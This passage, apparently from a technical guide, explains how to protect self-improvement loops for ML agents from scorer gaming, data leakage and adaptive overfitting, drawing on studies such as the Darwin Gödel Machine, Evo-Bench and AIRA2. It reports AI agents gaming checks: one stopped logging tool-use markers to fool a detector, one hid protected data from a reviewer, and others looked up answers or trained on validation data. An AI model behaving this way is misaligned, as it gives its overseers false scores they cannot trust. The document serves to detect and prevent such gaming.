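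The two locks together added about 2% to the median run time in the benign controls. With the natural agents, settings that locked the scorer took 25–31% longer than the open setting, while denying access to test data alone added only a few percent. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference between the benign and natural runs to the agents' behavior. The benign agent changes nothing and finishes quickly, whereas natural agents edit files and trigger more evaluations. The locked settings also add trusted checks and an extra calculation of the metric.

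If a loop handles one candidate at a time, runs that take 25–31% longer mean 20–24% fewer candidates in the same period. The slowdown should be smaller when training takes up most of the run. For example, the classifier might train for five minutes, while checking 1,000 predictions against their labels takes a fraction of a second. The slowdown should also be smaller if the trusted scorer runs once per submission instead of every time the agent tries something.

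### When the agent's own log is the evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine's metric-gaming case, mentioned earlier, began with an attempt to fix a fault. The language model behind its agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes made up tool use when its input grew very long. It wrote what looked like a command to run the tests, then a made-up report that they had all passed. Zhang and colleagues tasked the system with producing agents that didn't do this.

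To measure invented tool use, the researchers had the agent's software write special markers into the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent worked on three SWE-bench tasks and could score up to 2.0. It earned up to one point for logs without invented tool use and, once it had achieved that, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model.

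One agent scored 1.67 honestly. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use, and later versions tried remedies such as deleting invented calls from the output. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had stopped writing the markers into the log, although its instructions said not to change them. With no markers for the model to imitate, the detector would find nothing even if the model kept inventing tool calls.

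Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's code from the agents during self-modification, and hacking was more common when the code was left visible. But the detector still relied on a log that the agent's editable code produced. An acceptance rule based on the score alone would have ranked the hack above the honest solution.

The separation in the five steps above also has to cover this kind of evidence. For tool use, a program outside the agent's code could run each call and keep the log, so that no edit to the agent could erase the record of a real call. A scorer could then compare that log with what the model wrote.

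In this case, people found the problem by reading the code. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the system's traceable record of every change made the hack easy to detect. Reviewing an agent's edits to its own harness is a useful second defence, but here it caught the hack only after the false score had entered the archive.

### Attacking the scorer before the loop does

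Multi-step SWE treats any code an agent submits as potentially hostile. The benchmark has 69 projects with 574 steps in total, and at each step an agent extends the code it wrote in earlier steps, for instance by moving a Lua interpreter from one version of the language to the next. After each step, a scorer in a separate container receives a copy of the agent's folder.

The scorer builds the program from its source code and ignores any finished binary in the folder. It builds and runs the program as an unprivileged user, who can neither write the reward file nor read the expected outputs. Before computing the reward, it ends every process that the agent's code started. It gives a reward of zero if the build fails, a group of tests runs fewer cases than it should, or the scoring run exceeds its time limit. These rules address the flaw that isolation did not fix in the BenchShield estimates,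 in which a scorer counts a failure as a pass.

Speed is harder to score safely than accuracy because the scorer has to run the candidate's code while it measures. For these tasks, Zeng and colleagues have the scorer build its own timing program and confirm that the function it times is the one the library calls. The scorer also generates new inputs during scoring and uses different inputs for the correctness and speed tests, so that a function can't return answers it saved earlier.

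Zeng and colleagues then attacked their own scorers with submissions designed to earn the reward without doing the work. Several succeeded against early versions. A program that was supposed to compile Go code instead read the expected outputs from disk and passed 62 of 133 cases. The team then made those files readable only by the administrator account. To defeat the fake test class, they made the scorer's own test runner load first, and the score now travels through a channel that the agent can't write to. In a cryptography task, a cache that returned stored results for repeated inputs made one function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The scorer now changes the inputs slightly on every timed call.

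After each successful attack, the researchers added a check and tested it on both that attack and the reference solutions. The second test matters as much as the first, because a check that rejects legitimate solutions would push a loop away from good candidates.

A builder could do the same for the classifier before the loop starts. The test submissions might include scripts that print a perfect accuracy, try to open the label file, return only 300 predictions or leave a background process running, plus two or three legitimate scripts whose accuracy is known. If a fake earns a good score or a legitimate script fails, the scorer isn't ready. This method only closes loopholes that somebody has thought of, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that some of their scorers may still miss a fault or reject a valid solution.

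### Changing a scorer that candidates cannot edit

A locked scorer keeps the flaws it had when the loop started. If some of the search labels are wrong, the loop will favour classifiers that reproduce the errors. If the tasks become too easy, every candidate scores near the top and the scores no longer distinguish them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents couldn't alter how the system chose parents or kept its archive. Zhang and colleagues say this might limit how fast the system can accelerate its own progress, and suggest that future versions could evolve the tasks along with the agents.

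The loop's ordinary acceptance rule doesn't work for changes to the scorer. It keeps whatever raises the score, so it would accept a more lenient scorer even if the solutions were no better. The loop should instead accept a new scorer only if it separates good solutions from bad ones better than the old scorer does.

The lock only has to keep candidates from changing the scorer. The people who run the loop can still replace the scorer through a separate, slower procedure. An agent may suggest a change, for example after noticing that a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", but the suggestion goes into a queue and doesn't affect the current run. The builder then tests the new scorer on a saved collection of honest solutions and known hacks, as Zeng and colleagues did with each new check. If it passes, a person who can see the exact change approves or rejects it.

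After an approval, the controller has to rescore the incumbent and every archived version that might become a parent. Suppose that correcting the labels raises the incumbent from 86.2% to 87.5%. A new candidate that scores 87.0% on the corrected labels is worse than the incumbent, but it would beat the incumbent's old score. If the loop has kept each candidate's predictions, it can rescore them without training anything again. Similarly, BenchShield saves evidence from each run, so when its rule-based checker is revised, it can relabel old runs without running the agent again.

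Part of this procedure can be automated, as in the Veritas loop, which improves judging software. The official labels used to measure the loop's progress have to stay out of its reach, for the same reasons as the search labels in the classifier example, and people still have to decide when the labels need correcting. Zhang and colleagues raise the possibility of making this arrangement permanent by giving a self-improving system one part that can't be modified and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

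Slow approval is a drawback when someone discovers a serious hole in the scorer during a run. The loop would keep rewarding the exploit and building on the results until a corrected scorer was ready. The builder should be able to pause the loop at once without anyone's approval, because a pause can't raise a candidate's score. The new scorer can then go through the usual tests before the search resumes.

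## Checking candidates for data leakage

Atinafu and Cohen's tests showed that, besides locking the scorer, a loop has to stop candidates from reading the test data. Evaluation data can also reach a candidate that never opens a forbidden file.

### Six routes

The most direct route is to read the evaluation files, as the script that loads every image in its folder does.

Leaks also occur in preprocessing, the steps that clean and convert raw data before training. A script might use the whole dataset to fill in missing values or choose the most useful columns before separating the training rows from the held-out rows, which lets the held-out rows influence training. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. The usual remedy is to split the data first. According to the survey, this remedy is well known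 but rare in published code.

Duplicates and related records can end up on both sides of a split. If a photographer took five pictures of the same cat within a second, a classifier trained on four of them will easily recognize the fifth. Scripts that blend similar records to generate extra examples of a rare class can also create such pairs. If they do this before the split, near-copies of held-out records enter the training set.

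If a script splits time-ordered data randomly, information from the future leaks into training. A model might train on Wednesday's sales and then be tested on predicting Tuesday's. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build AI systems for simulated business users, classes this as a safety failure. A single column can also leak future information. For example, an account's closing date perfectly predicts which past customers cancelled, but it is blank for every customer who has yet to decide.

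Answers can also come from outside the dataset. They may be on the internet, as the fixes for SWE-bench issues are, or the proposer's language model may have been trained on the tasks and their answers. Even if all six routes are closed, repeated scoring slowly leaks information about the search set.

### A leak worth 25 percentage points

Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the records in that category. It is a standard technique, but it leaks if the averages include held-out records.

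Suppose a loop is searching for a model that predicts which of 2,000 customers will cancel a subscription. Half of them cancel, and nothing in the data helps to predict which half, so no model can average more than 50% accuracy without leakage. Each postcode has two customers, one in the training set and one in the search set. The proposer adds a column with the share of customers in each postcode who cancelled, but its script calculates the column before splitting the data.

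In the training set, customers with 0% in this column always stayed and customers with 100% always cancelled, so the model learns to trust the column. On average, the 1,000 search customers fall into four equal groups:

| Training customer | Search customer | New column | Model's prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | Stayed | 0% | Stays | 250 of 250 |
| Cancelled | Cancelled | 100% | Cancels | 250 of 250 |
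| Stayed | Cancelled | 50% | A guess | 125 of 250 |
| Cancelled | Stayed | 50% | A guess | 125 of 250 |

The search score is 75% because half of each value in the column comes from the outcome the model has to predict. For 1,000 new customers from the same postcodes, the column comes only from other people's outcomes, and accuracy falls to 50%. The search score would also have been 50% if the script had calculated the column from the training customers alone.

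Larger categories weaken the leak because each customer's outcome makes up a smaller share of the average. With ten customers per postcode, the same mistake would produce a score of about 62%. With fifty, it would be about 56%.

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, found the same pattern after adding a column of meaningless categories to eight small datasets. Sharma measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Leaky target encoding raised it by 5.87 percentage points when each category had about two records, 1.24 points with ten and 0.61 points with fifty. These gains are smaller than in the customer example partly because most of the datasets already contained useful information, which left less room for the leak to raise the score.

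Sharma also compared five kinds of leak in 600 paired runs, each pair using the same data, split and type of model. The leaks that exposed held-out labels had the largest effects. Target encoding added 2.42 points on average, choosing columns with the held-out labels added 1.93, and copying a fifth of the test records into the training set added 1.52. Scaling the data or filling in missing values using all the records changed the score by about a tenth of a point or less. The tests covered only simple models on tables with two classes, so the effects may differ in size for an image classifier.

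A leak can be much larger when a script has many columns to choose from. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, give an example with 200 rows, 10,000 columns of random numbers and random labels. The script picks the 25 columns that best match the labels before splitting the data, and reports 76% accuracy where about 50% is possible.

### Fixing the splits before the run

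A builder can check for leakage at four points, and each check covers different routes:

| Route | Fixed splits | Reading the code | Limits during the run | Tests after a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation files | Work if labels stay elsewhere | Finds obvious file reads | Block and log access | Fresh data exposes it |
| Joint preprocessing | Protect labels, but not inputs the script receives | Finds many cases | Miss it | Fresh data exposes it |
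| Duplicates and related records | Work if the builder knows which records are related | Finds copies the script makes, not those already in the data | Miss them | Fresh data without related records exposes them |
| Future information | Work if the split follows time and late columns are gone | Usually misses it | Miss it | Only later data exposes it |
| Published answers | Miss them | Finds some pasted answers | Block or scan downloads | Unpublished tasks expose them |
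| Proposer's training data | Miss it | Usually misses it | Miss it | Unpublished tasks expose it |

Fixed splits prevent the most damage for the least effort. In the classifier example, the builder removes duplicate photographs, puts all photographs from one burst on the same side of the split, and gives the script no access to the search labels. The script can still use the search images, for instance to compute an average brightness, but in Sharma's tests leaks of this kind had almost no effect.

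While an agent is building its system, AppSci-Bench gives it a database without any of the records that evaluation cases touch. The benchmark starts the full database only after the agent's container has stopped, because a background process left by the agent could otherwise reach it at the same address. One of the seven tasks uses the same database for building and evaluation, because its answers are totals calculated from ordinary records. For that task, the benchmark withholds the questions instead.

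The builder needs to understand the data to make a good split. If many patients had several medical scans, a random split of the scans will put some patients in both the training and test sets. The split looks correct to anyone who doesn't know about the repeat scans, and no later check of the code will reveal the problem.

### MLE-STAR's leakage checker

In some loops the builder doesn't control how the data is split into training and validation sets. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from Google Cloud that writes machine-learning scripts for Kaggle competitions. It searches the web for suitable models, then improves the script one block at a time. Each script splits the competition's training data, trains a model and prints its own validation score, which the loop uses to decide what to keep. A leak anywhere in the script therefore directly affects the score.

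MLE-STAR passes every script through a leakage checker before running it. The checker consists of two requests to a language model.

1. The model receives the whole script. It has to copy out, word for word, the block that preprocesses the validation and test data. It also has to check that the script trains only on training samples, that it doesn't train on the validation samples before printing the final score, and that preprocessing lets no validation or test information into training. It returns the block with the verdict "Yes Data Leakage" or "No Data Leakage".
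2. If the verdict is yes, a second request tells the model that validation and test samples are influencing training and asks for a corrected block. The request adds that earlier code already defines all the variables, so the model should only modify the block. MLE-STAR then replaces the old block with the new one and leaves the rest of the script alone.

In one example, a script joined the training and test tables and filled in missing ages and spending figures with medians from the combined data. The corrected script calculated the medians from the training data and applied them to the test data. The correction was right, although Sharma's results suggest that this leak would barely have changed the score.

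A more serious case came from a competition to predict which passengers of a fictional spaceship were transported to another dimension. With the checker switched off, MLE-STAR's changes had these effects:

| Accuracy | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 81.88% | 86.77% |
| Test | 80.33% | 73.43% |

The language model built new columns from the outcome itself, which is missing from the test data. The loop measured a gain of almost 5 points, while true performance fell by almost 7.

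This case shows that the failure happens, but it is weak evidence that the checker prevents it. Nam and colleagues do not report the same run with the checker on, or how often the checker misses a leak or raises a false alarm. In a separate comparison, MLE-STAR averaged 80.91% on this competition over five runs. That result is consistent with the checker working but could have other explanations.

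MLE-STAR's leakage check replaces only one block of code, so a second leak elsewhere in the script can survive, and the procedure doesn't recheck the script after the correction. In most of the experiments, the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote and checked the scripts, so it may have missed its own mistakes. The check also can't detect whether the model remembers a competition from its training. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the model's training data may have included public discussions of the competitions. They asked a language model to compare MLE-STAR's solutions with those discussions, and it judged the solutions sufficiently novel.

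Simple rules can make some of the same corrections as a language model. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) finds the line that splits the data and moves it above the preprocessing. A reviewer can predict exactly what this edit will do, which isn't true of a language model's rewrite, but the rule only fixes leaks that fit this pattern.

### How well tools find leaks in code

Yang and colleagues tested a tool that reads code without running it. It follows each dataset through the script and marks operations that combine several rows, such as averaging. If the result of such an operation on held-out rows reaches the training step, the tool reports a leak. It also reports overlap between training and test data, and repeated use of test data.

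The researchers labelled 100 public notebooks by hand, and the tool could process 94 of them. Of the 41 leaks it reported, 40 were real (97.6% precision), but it found only 40 of the 59 leaks present (67.8% recall). Six of the 19 misses involved libraries the tool didn't support. More than half of the leaks in the sample were repeated uses of the same test data, a kind the tool found less reliably than the others.

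The tool's overall accuracy was 92.9%, but a tool that never reported a leak would have scored 79%. The tool made 282 yes-or-no judgments, three per notebook, and the correct answer was "no leak" for 223 of them.

People also make mistakes at this task. The researcher who labelled the notebooks compared the labels with the tool's results, consulted a colleague, and then corrected the labels for seven notebooks.

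In *Data leakage detection in machine learning code*, Alturayeif and Hassine (2025) trained language models to recognize leaks instead of writing rules to detect them. Only 115 of their 1,904 code snippets contained a leak. CodeBERT, a small model for programming languages, had 83% precision and 64% recall, averaged over five training runs. These figures are rough because the test set contained only about two dozen leaks. Choosing the most informative snippets for people to label cut the labels needed from 1,523 to 698. This approach also gave the best results overall, better than prompting a GPT model.

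Both tools therefore missed about a third of the leaks. Current coding models can probably do better, but each miss does more harm in a loop. If 50 of 1,000 candidates leak and a checker finds 68% of them, 16 get through, and one of them may well become the next incumbent. Reading code is fast enough to do for every candidate (Yang and colleagues' tool took about three seconds per notebook), but a candidate that passes may still leak.

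Some leaks are not visible in the code. Yang and colleagues exclude leaks caused by columns that give away the label or by incorrect splits of related or time-ordered rows, because finding them requires knowing what the data means. For example, a line that loads a column called "status" looks the same whether someone filled in that column before or after the outcome.

### Checks during and after the run

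File permissions and access logs work even if the code hides a file's name. But they don't help when the leak is in data the script is allowed to read, such as a copy of a test photograph in the training folder.

Searching the logs for signs of leaked answers is much less reliable than blocking access. Before any scored runs, the AppSci-Bench team searched everything the agents could see in recorded runs, including files and calls to language models. The search produced 348 hits across seven tasks, and a person who read them found no real leaks. Agents had used the phrase "ground truth" for test cases they had made up. The team had deliberately made the search oversensitive. That is reasonable for seven tasks, but the false alarms would overwhelm a reviewer in a loop with thousands of candidates.

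After a run, an unusually large gain is a reason to look for a leak. In the spaceship case, the gap between validation and test accuracy grew from 1.6 to 13.3 points. But a threshold for suspicious gains would probably miss the average leak in Sharma's tests, because a two-point gain looks like ordinary progress.

For scripts that do their own splitting, the builder can turn Yang and colleagues' random-data example into a test. The controller shuffles all the labels and runs the script again. A ten-class classifier without leakage should then score about 10%, and a much higher score means the script is using held-out labels. This test can't detect columns that leak future information, because shuffling destroys their link to the outcome. It also takes a full training run, so it makes most sense for candidates the loop is about to accept.

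Answers that the proposer's model learned in training are harder to find. *SrDetection* (2026) tries to determine whether a code sample was in a model's training data by using rewritten versions of it that do the same thing. Whether a model solves a task is a poor guide to whether the task was in its training data. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026) describes two programming tasks that DeepSeek-Coder failed. After further training on data that included both, the model solved one and still failed the other, although its code moved closer to the reference solutions.

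In a loop that improves an agent's harness, if the current harness and the candidate use the same language model, answers the model has memorized raise both scores. The comparison is unfair if the candidate gets the model to recall more of those answers, for example by prompting it to name the source of each task. Testing both harnesses on newly written, unpublished tasks would show whether the candidate's higher score comes from recall.

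### Evo-Bench: when an agent needs to see the answers

The checks so far keep answers away from the agent that writes the candidates, but *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) could not do this. The benchmark measures how well one agent, the evolver, improves the harness of another, the policy agent, whose language model stays fixed. The evolver can read the expected answers, scores and full work records for 160 validation tasks, because it needs them to understand why the policy agent failed. It gets up to 20 formal evaluations, and the benchmark then tests the final harness on 448 different tasks.

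An evolver could raise its validation score by passing the answers to the policy agent. Huang and colleagues therefore separate what the two agents can reach:

| | Can read | Can write |
|---|---|---|
| Evolver | Validation tasks, answers, scores and work records | The policy agent's harness and a scratch folder |
| Policy agent | A fixed copy of the harness and a task without its answer | A new, empty workspace for each task |

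The scoring code, task lists and evaluation count stay on the host machine, outside the evolver's control. The 448 final tasks are used only after the harness is frozen, and the evolver never sees the results.

The evolver could still leak answers by writing them into the harness's code, so the system scans the code and the work records for this. Answers to validation tasks would also not raise the final score, because they would be useless on the final tasks. A loop that used only the validation score would not have this second protection.

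Huang and colleagues also considered blocking the internet, which would have been the simplest way to keep published answers out. But two of the five task collections test whether an agent can research difficult questions, and the benchmark could not have measured this ability without web access. The initial harness, which had only a command shell, scored 11.7 out of 100 on these collections. The best evolved harness scored 46.5, and evolvers made much of their progress in this area by building tools for searching and reading web pages.

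A scanner checks what the web and shell tools return for known signs of benchmark datasets, answer keys and evaluation files. It checks the material that reaches the policy agent, not the search terms, so a failed or blocked request carries no penalty. If a match is confirmed, the system records its source and sets the score for that attempt to zero before calculating any averages. A loop can use the same rule to remove the incentive to keep a harness that finds answer keys.

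This kind of scanner detects only known patterns, and an agent can disguise what it has retrieved. Huang and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's coding agent Codex review the complete records of both agents in every run for protected information and attempts to hide it. MiniMax M3 was the only one of the nine models tested as evolvers that showed such evasion. The researchers set the affected scores to zero and reported a corrected overall score of 41.4, compared with 29.7 for the initial harness. They give no error rate for the review, so it may have missed other cases.

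A benchmark can correct its scores afterwards, because it only has to publish accurate results. But an improvement loop would have to finish the review before accepting a harness, because later changes build on that harness.

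## Splitting the data and limiting what scores reveal

A search set's labels can leak even if no candidate opens the label file, because every score depends on them. Suppose the images fall into ten classes and the scorer lists which of the 1,000 search images the classifier got right. A script that answers "cat" for every image then reveals all the cats. Nine such scripts, each using a different class, reveal every label, because the remaining images must belong to the tenth class. If the scorer returns only the accuracy, a script can still recover the labels by changing its answer for one image at a time and checking whether the accuracy moves by 0.1 percentage points, though this takes thousands of submissions.

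Even without such an attack, repeated scoring leads to adaptive overfitting. The builder can limit this by holding back more than one set of data and by returning less of each result to the proposer.

### Search, selection and test sets

Scores on the search set guide the loop, so they become less trustworthy as the search goes on. The loop uses a held-out selection set only once, to choose among the finalists. A test set then measures the chosen version, and nobody acts on the result.

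The selection set helps because it involves far fewer comparisons. In the earlier example, the best of 100 equally good scripts scored about 2.5 standard errors above its true accuracy. If the loop sends the top five to a selection set of 1,000 new images, the best of the five will score about 1.2 standard errors too high, or 1.3 percentage points. Only one classifier reaches the test set, so luck is as likely to lower its score as to raise it.

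Candidates can't train on held-back images, which lowers their accuracy somewhat. After selecting a winning script, the loop can recover most of that accuracy by retraining the script on everything except the test set. The test set remains useful only if it doesn't influence the search. If the builder restarts the loop with other settings because of a disappointing test score, the test set has become another selection set.

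### AIRA2: fixed splits and hidden labels

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent from Meta that enters past Kaggle competitions and uses all three kinds of set. Before a run starts, the system randomly splits the competition's labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for the search set and 10% for the selection set. The competition's own test set stays separate.

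Eight agents work in parallel, each with its own graphics processor. Whenever an agent finishes a task, a controller program picks a parent from the scored solutions, favouring high scorers, and assigns the agent a new task. About 15% of tasks combine two parents. No agent waits for another, so eight agents try about eight times as many candidates as one. Each agent writes and debugs its code in a container, then submits it. The controller evaluates the submission in a separate container and returns only the search score, so the agent never sees the search labels or any score on the selection set.

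The tests covered 30 competitions from MLE-bench, with three 72-hour runs on each. The figures below are average percentile ranks, which show how a submission would have placed among the competition's human entrants (100 is first place). The standard errors are 3 to 4 points.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system with Gemini 3.1 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| Full system with Gemini 3.0 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
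| Gemini 3.0, one agent | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 3.0, eight agents that never build on earlier solutions | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 3.0, agents score their own work | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The best competing system, CobraAgent, scored 72.7 after 24 hours on one graphics processor. AIRA2 scored 71.7 after three hours on eight processors, which is the same total processor time. AIRA2's lead at 24 hours therefore depends heavily on having more hardware. However, the competing systems could train on all the labelled data, while AIRA2 held out a fifth of it and did not retrain its final solutions with that fifth included.

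The last row of the table covers agents working without the evaluation protocol. They chose their own validation splits, wrote their own scoring code and reported the results, as in several earlier systems. Researchers had blamed overfitting when such systems stopped improving or got worse during long runs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the cause was evaluation noise. Lucky splits and faulty scoring code made poor solutions look good, and the search then built on them.

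Their best evidence comes from the full system. The solutions with the highest search scores kept improving on the test set for 72 hours. If the agents had been fitting quirks of the search set, those test results would have steadily worsened. Choosing the final solution by its selection score instead of its search score made little difference. Choosing it by its test score, which is impossible in a real competition, would have added only about 4 points. Adaptive overfitting was therefore small in these runs.

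The comparison with self-scoring agents is weaker evidence about noise because removing the protocol changed three things at once: who computed the score, whether the split was fixed, and whether the agents could see the labels. Based on the table, the protocol added 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 hours (the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4). This is a large benefit, but the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. The table also shows little decline without the protocol, since the fall from 56.8 to 56.3 is far smaller than the standard error.

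"Noise" here also includes bugs in the scoring code. In one competition, an agent had to predict which of three outcomes occurred. Its code stored the true outcomes as words but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned an error of exactly zero, whatever the predictions were. Repeating the evaluation on another split would have given the same perfect score, and no correctly scored solution could have beaten it. A fixed split alone would not solve this problem, but an external scorer does.

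The result also covers only a limited number of attempts. On competitions with long training times, an agent with one processor might evaluate 1 to 20 candidates a day, so eight agents would evaluate at most about 480 in three days. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may still appear with more computing power. Their results suggest that builders first take scoring away from the agents and fix the split. A separate selection set added little here but should matter more in a loop that tries thousands of candidates.

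Hiding the labels doesn't help if the same answers are public. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best recorded result on 11. The researchers then read all the solution code and found that only six of the 11 wins came from clean methods. On a question-answering task about financial reports, an agent had downloaded the original dataset, built a lookup table of the answers and scored a perfect 1.0, compared with the previous best of 0.78.

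### Returning one bit

A loop can also withhold the score and report only whether the agent's latest model beat the best one so far. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this scheme in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They adapted it from the Ladder, a method for competition leaderboards that returns a rounded score.

Claude Opus agents edited training scripts for eight datasets: census records, gene data, film reviews, two image-classification sets, and one set each for training an image generator, a language model and a model that predicts human preferences. In one version of the experiment the agents received exact scores, and in the other they received one bit of feedback per submission. The researchers ran each version three times per dataset and evaluated the models on holdout data that the agents never saw. The agents with one-bit feedback matched or slightly beat those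 with exact scores on all eight datasets.

A single bit may be enough because these agents mostly chose between quite different approaches, such as two types of network, and the better one won clearly. The finding may not carry over to a search for gains of a tenth of a point. One bit also doesn't show how close the agent came, so if an early model gets a lucky score, the agent may get "no" many times in a row while making real progress.

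The main advantage of one-bit feedback is that it allows a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured accuracy of a model differs from its true accuracy by no more than

ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of examples in the search set and N is the number of different feedback histories that could have led to that model. The argument has three steps:

1. Fix the training data and the agent's random choices. The agent will now do the same thing whenever it receives the same bits, so each possible history leads to one particular model.
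2. Those N models don't depend on the search labels, because the definition covers every possible history and not just the one that occurred. For any one of them, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured accuracy is likely to be from the true accuracy.
3. The real history is one of the N, but nobody knows in advance which. The formula therefore has to allow for an unlucky measurement on any of them, which is why the margin grows with N.

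Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, with n = 5,000. They divided a total δ of 0.05 equally among the seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so N, the number of possible histories, is 1 and the margin is about 2.4 percentage points. By the seventh improvement, the other six could have occurred at any of 49 submissions, so N is about 14 million and the margin is about 4.7 points.

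Because N appears inside a logarithm, 14 million histories only double the margin. Richer feedback allows vastly more histories. Applying the same formula to 50 submissions and 5,000 examples gives:

| Feedback after each submission | Most information it can carry | Margin after 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong for every example | 5,000 bits | No useful limit |
| Exact accuracy | About 12 bits | About 21 points |
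| Better than the best so far, with at most seven improvements | 1 bit | 4.7 points |

These are worst-case figures, and ordinary agents did not come close to them. Agents given exact scores did not visibly overfit on any of the eight datasets, although they ran for up to several hundred iterations. The experiment therefore shows that one-bit feedback can give a builder a much stronger guarantee without slowing the search, at least on tasks like these. It does not show that one-bit feedback prevented any overfitting.

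The guarantee is still loose for small search sets and long runs. With the 1,000 images in the classifier example, the margins would be 5.3 and 10.5 points, too wide to confirm a one-point gain. Even with 5,000 examples, a run of 1,000 submissions with up to 50 improvements would have a margin of about 14 points. Bertran and colleagues derive a tighter formula for classifiers with high accuracy. For their final CIFAR-10 model, which scored about 94%, it narrows the range from 4.7 points either way to 2.5 points below and 2.0 above. On the five classification datasets, validation and holdout accuracy actually differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points.

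The builder also has to set the limits on submissions and improvements before the run and stop the loop when it reaches either limit. Without limits, an agent could still recover the labels one bit at a time by changing single predictions. The formula assumes that the agent learns about the search set only from the bits, so the guarantee fails if a script can read the label file or the language model memorized the dataset during training.

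### Reproducing a result from a short description

Bertran and colleagues also tested for overfitting after the search. One agent read the full record of a run and described the winning method in at most 32 tokens, which is roughly 20 to 25 words. A new agent received only this description and the training data and built a model. The description has room for details such as a learning rate and a network type, but not for the labels of thousands of validation examples. If the new model does as well as the original, the gain probably came from the method.

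At 38 of the 41 points where the original agent set a new best score, the new models beat the original's validation result or came within 5% of it. The three failures were on image classification, where the short description left out necessary details. When the researchers tried an empty description on six datasets, the new agent did only about as well as the original agent's first attempt, so the descriptions did carry useful information.

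The researchers then tried to make the agents overfit. They put the validation examples and labels in the agents' workspace and told the agents that their "SOLE OBJECTIVE" was to maximize the validation score. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The agents had trained on the validation data, for example by adding it to the training set or by using only validation data in a second phase of training.

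Short descriptions worked well for detecting these cases. With a limit of 128 tokens, the new models fell clearly short of the original at all 38 inflated checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. A loop could run the same check before it accepts a large gain, though this would take at least one more training run. The check would work better for overfitting this blatant than for a one-point gain from a lucky search, which is well within the 5% tolerance.

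The 38 cases don't show how often access to the data alone would lead an agent to overfit, because the researchers also changed the instructions and, for several datasets, shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. For example, they cut the CIFAR-10 validation set from 5,000 images to 200. For three datasets they changed only the instructions and the access, and agents still trained on the validation data. Small or noisy validation sets were therefore not necessary for this behavior, though the pressure to score highly may have been.

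### Does seeing more data cause overfitting?

Like the evolver in Evo-Bench, the proposer in a harness loop usually needs more than a score. In *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), the proposer reads compiler errors, failing tests and crash traces from the tasks that guide the search. Its goal is a harness whose code both works and resists attack. The loop searched on 30 tasks from SecRepoBench, a collection of real C and C++ projects with security flaws. The researchers held back 30 more tasks with the same types of crash and another 30 with new types.

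They compared Harmony Harness with two earlier approaches: the Darwin Gödel Machine, with both goals combined into one score, and Meta-Harness, which rewrites the whole harness after each round. The table shows how many percentage points each loop added to the share of tasks with secure code, averaged over three runs.

| Loop | Search tasks | New tasks, familiar crash types | New tasks, new crash types |
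|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | +20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Meta-Harness, both goals | +16.6 | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| Harmony Harness | +36.6 | +26.6 | +20.0 |

Yu and colleagues emphasize the last column and attribute the lost gains to the change in task type. But the two earlier approaches had already lost nearly all their gains on new tasks with familiar crash types. This looks more like overfitting to the 30 search tasks, or luck on them, than a failure to handle unfamiliar problems. Yu and colleagues also mention a "100/100/100 artifact", which they treat as reward hacking, and conclude that any acceptance rule based only on feedback from the search tasks can be exploited.

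Differences in how much evaluation data the proposer can see might explain why these loops overfit and the ones in the other two studies mostly didn't. The agents in AIRA2 and in the ordinary runs by Bertran and colleagues saw only scores or single bits. When agents had the examples and labels, they trained on them. The proposer in Harmony Harness had a level of access between these two, since it could see detailed results but not the held-out tasks, and its loss of gains was also in between.

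However, the studies also differ in sample size, which matters at least as much. Bertran and colleagues used between 5,000 and 50,000 validation examples for most datasets, while the harness loops had 30 tasks. With n = 30 and a total δ of 0.05, the formula above gives a margin of about 25 points for a single harness, even if nobody has used its score to choose anything. A loop that picks the best of many harnesses on so few tasks will overestimate the winner's performance, no matter how little feedback it returns.

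Detailed feedback can also produce improvements that carry over to new tasks. Harmony Harness kept more than half of its security gain on the unfamiliar tasks. In a separate comparison, a harness developed without real execution feedback won on the search tasks but produced working, secure code for 35.0% of the 60 held-out tasks, compared with 43.3% for the original harness. Harnesses developed with that feedback reached up to 58.3% before the researchers added task-by-task planning. The loop also edited those harnesses differently, so feedback may not explain the whole difference. The evolver in Evo-Bench could read every validation answer, and its harnesses still improved on different tasks.

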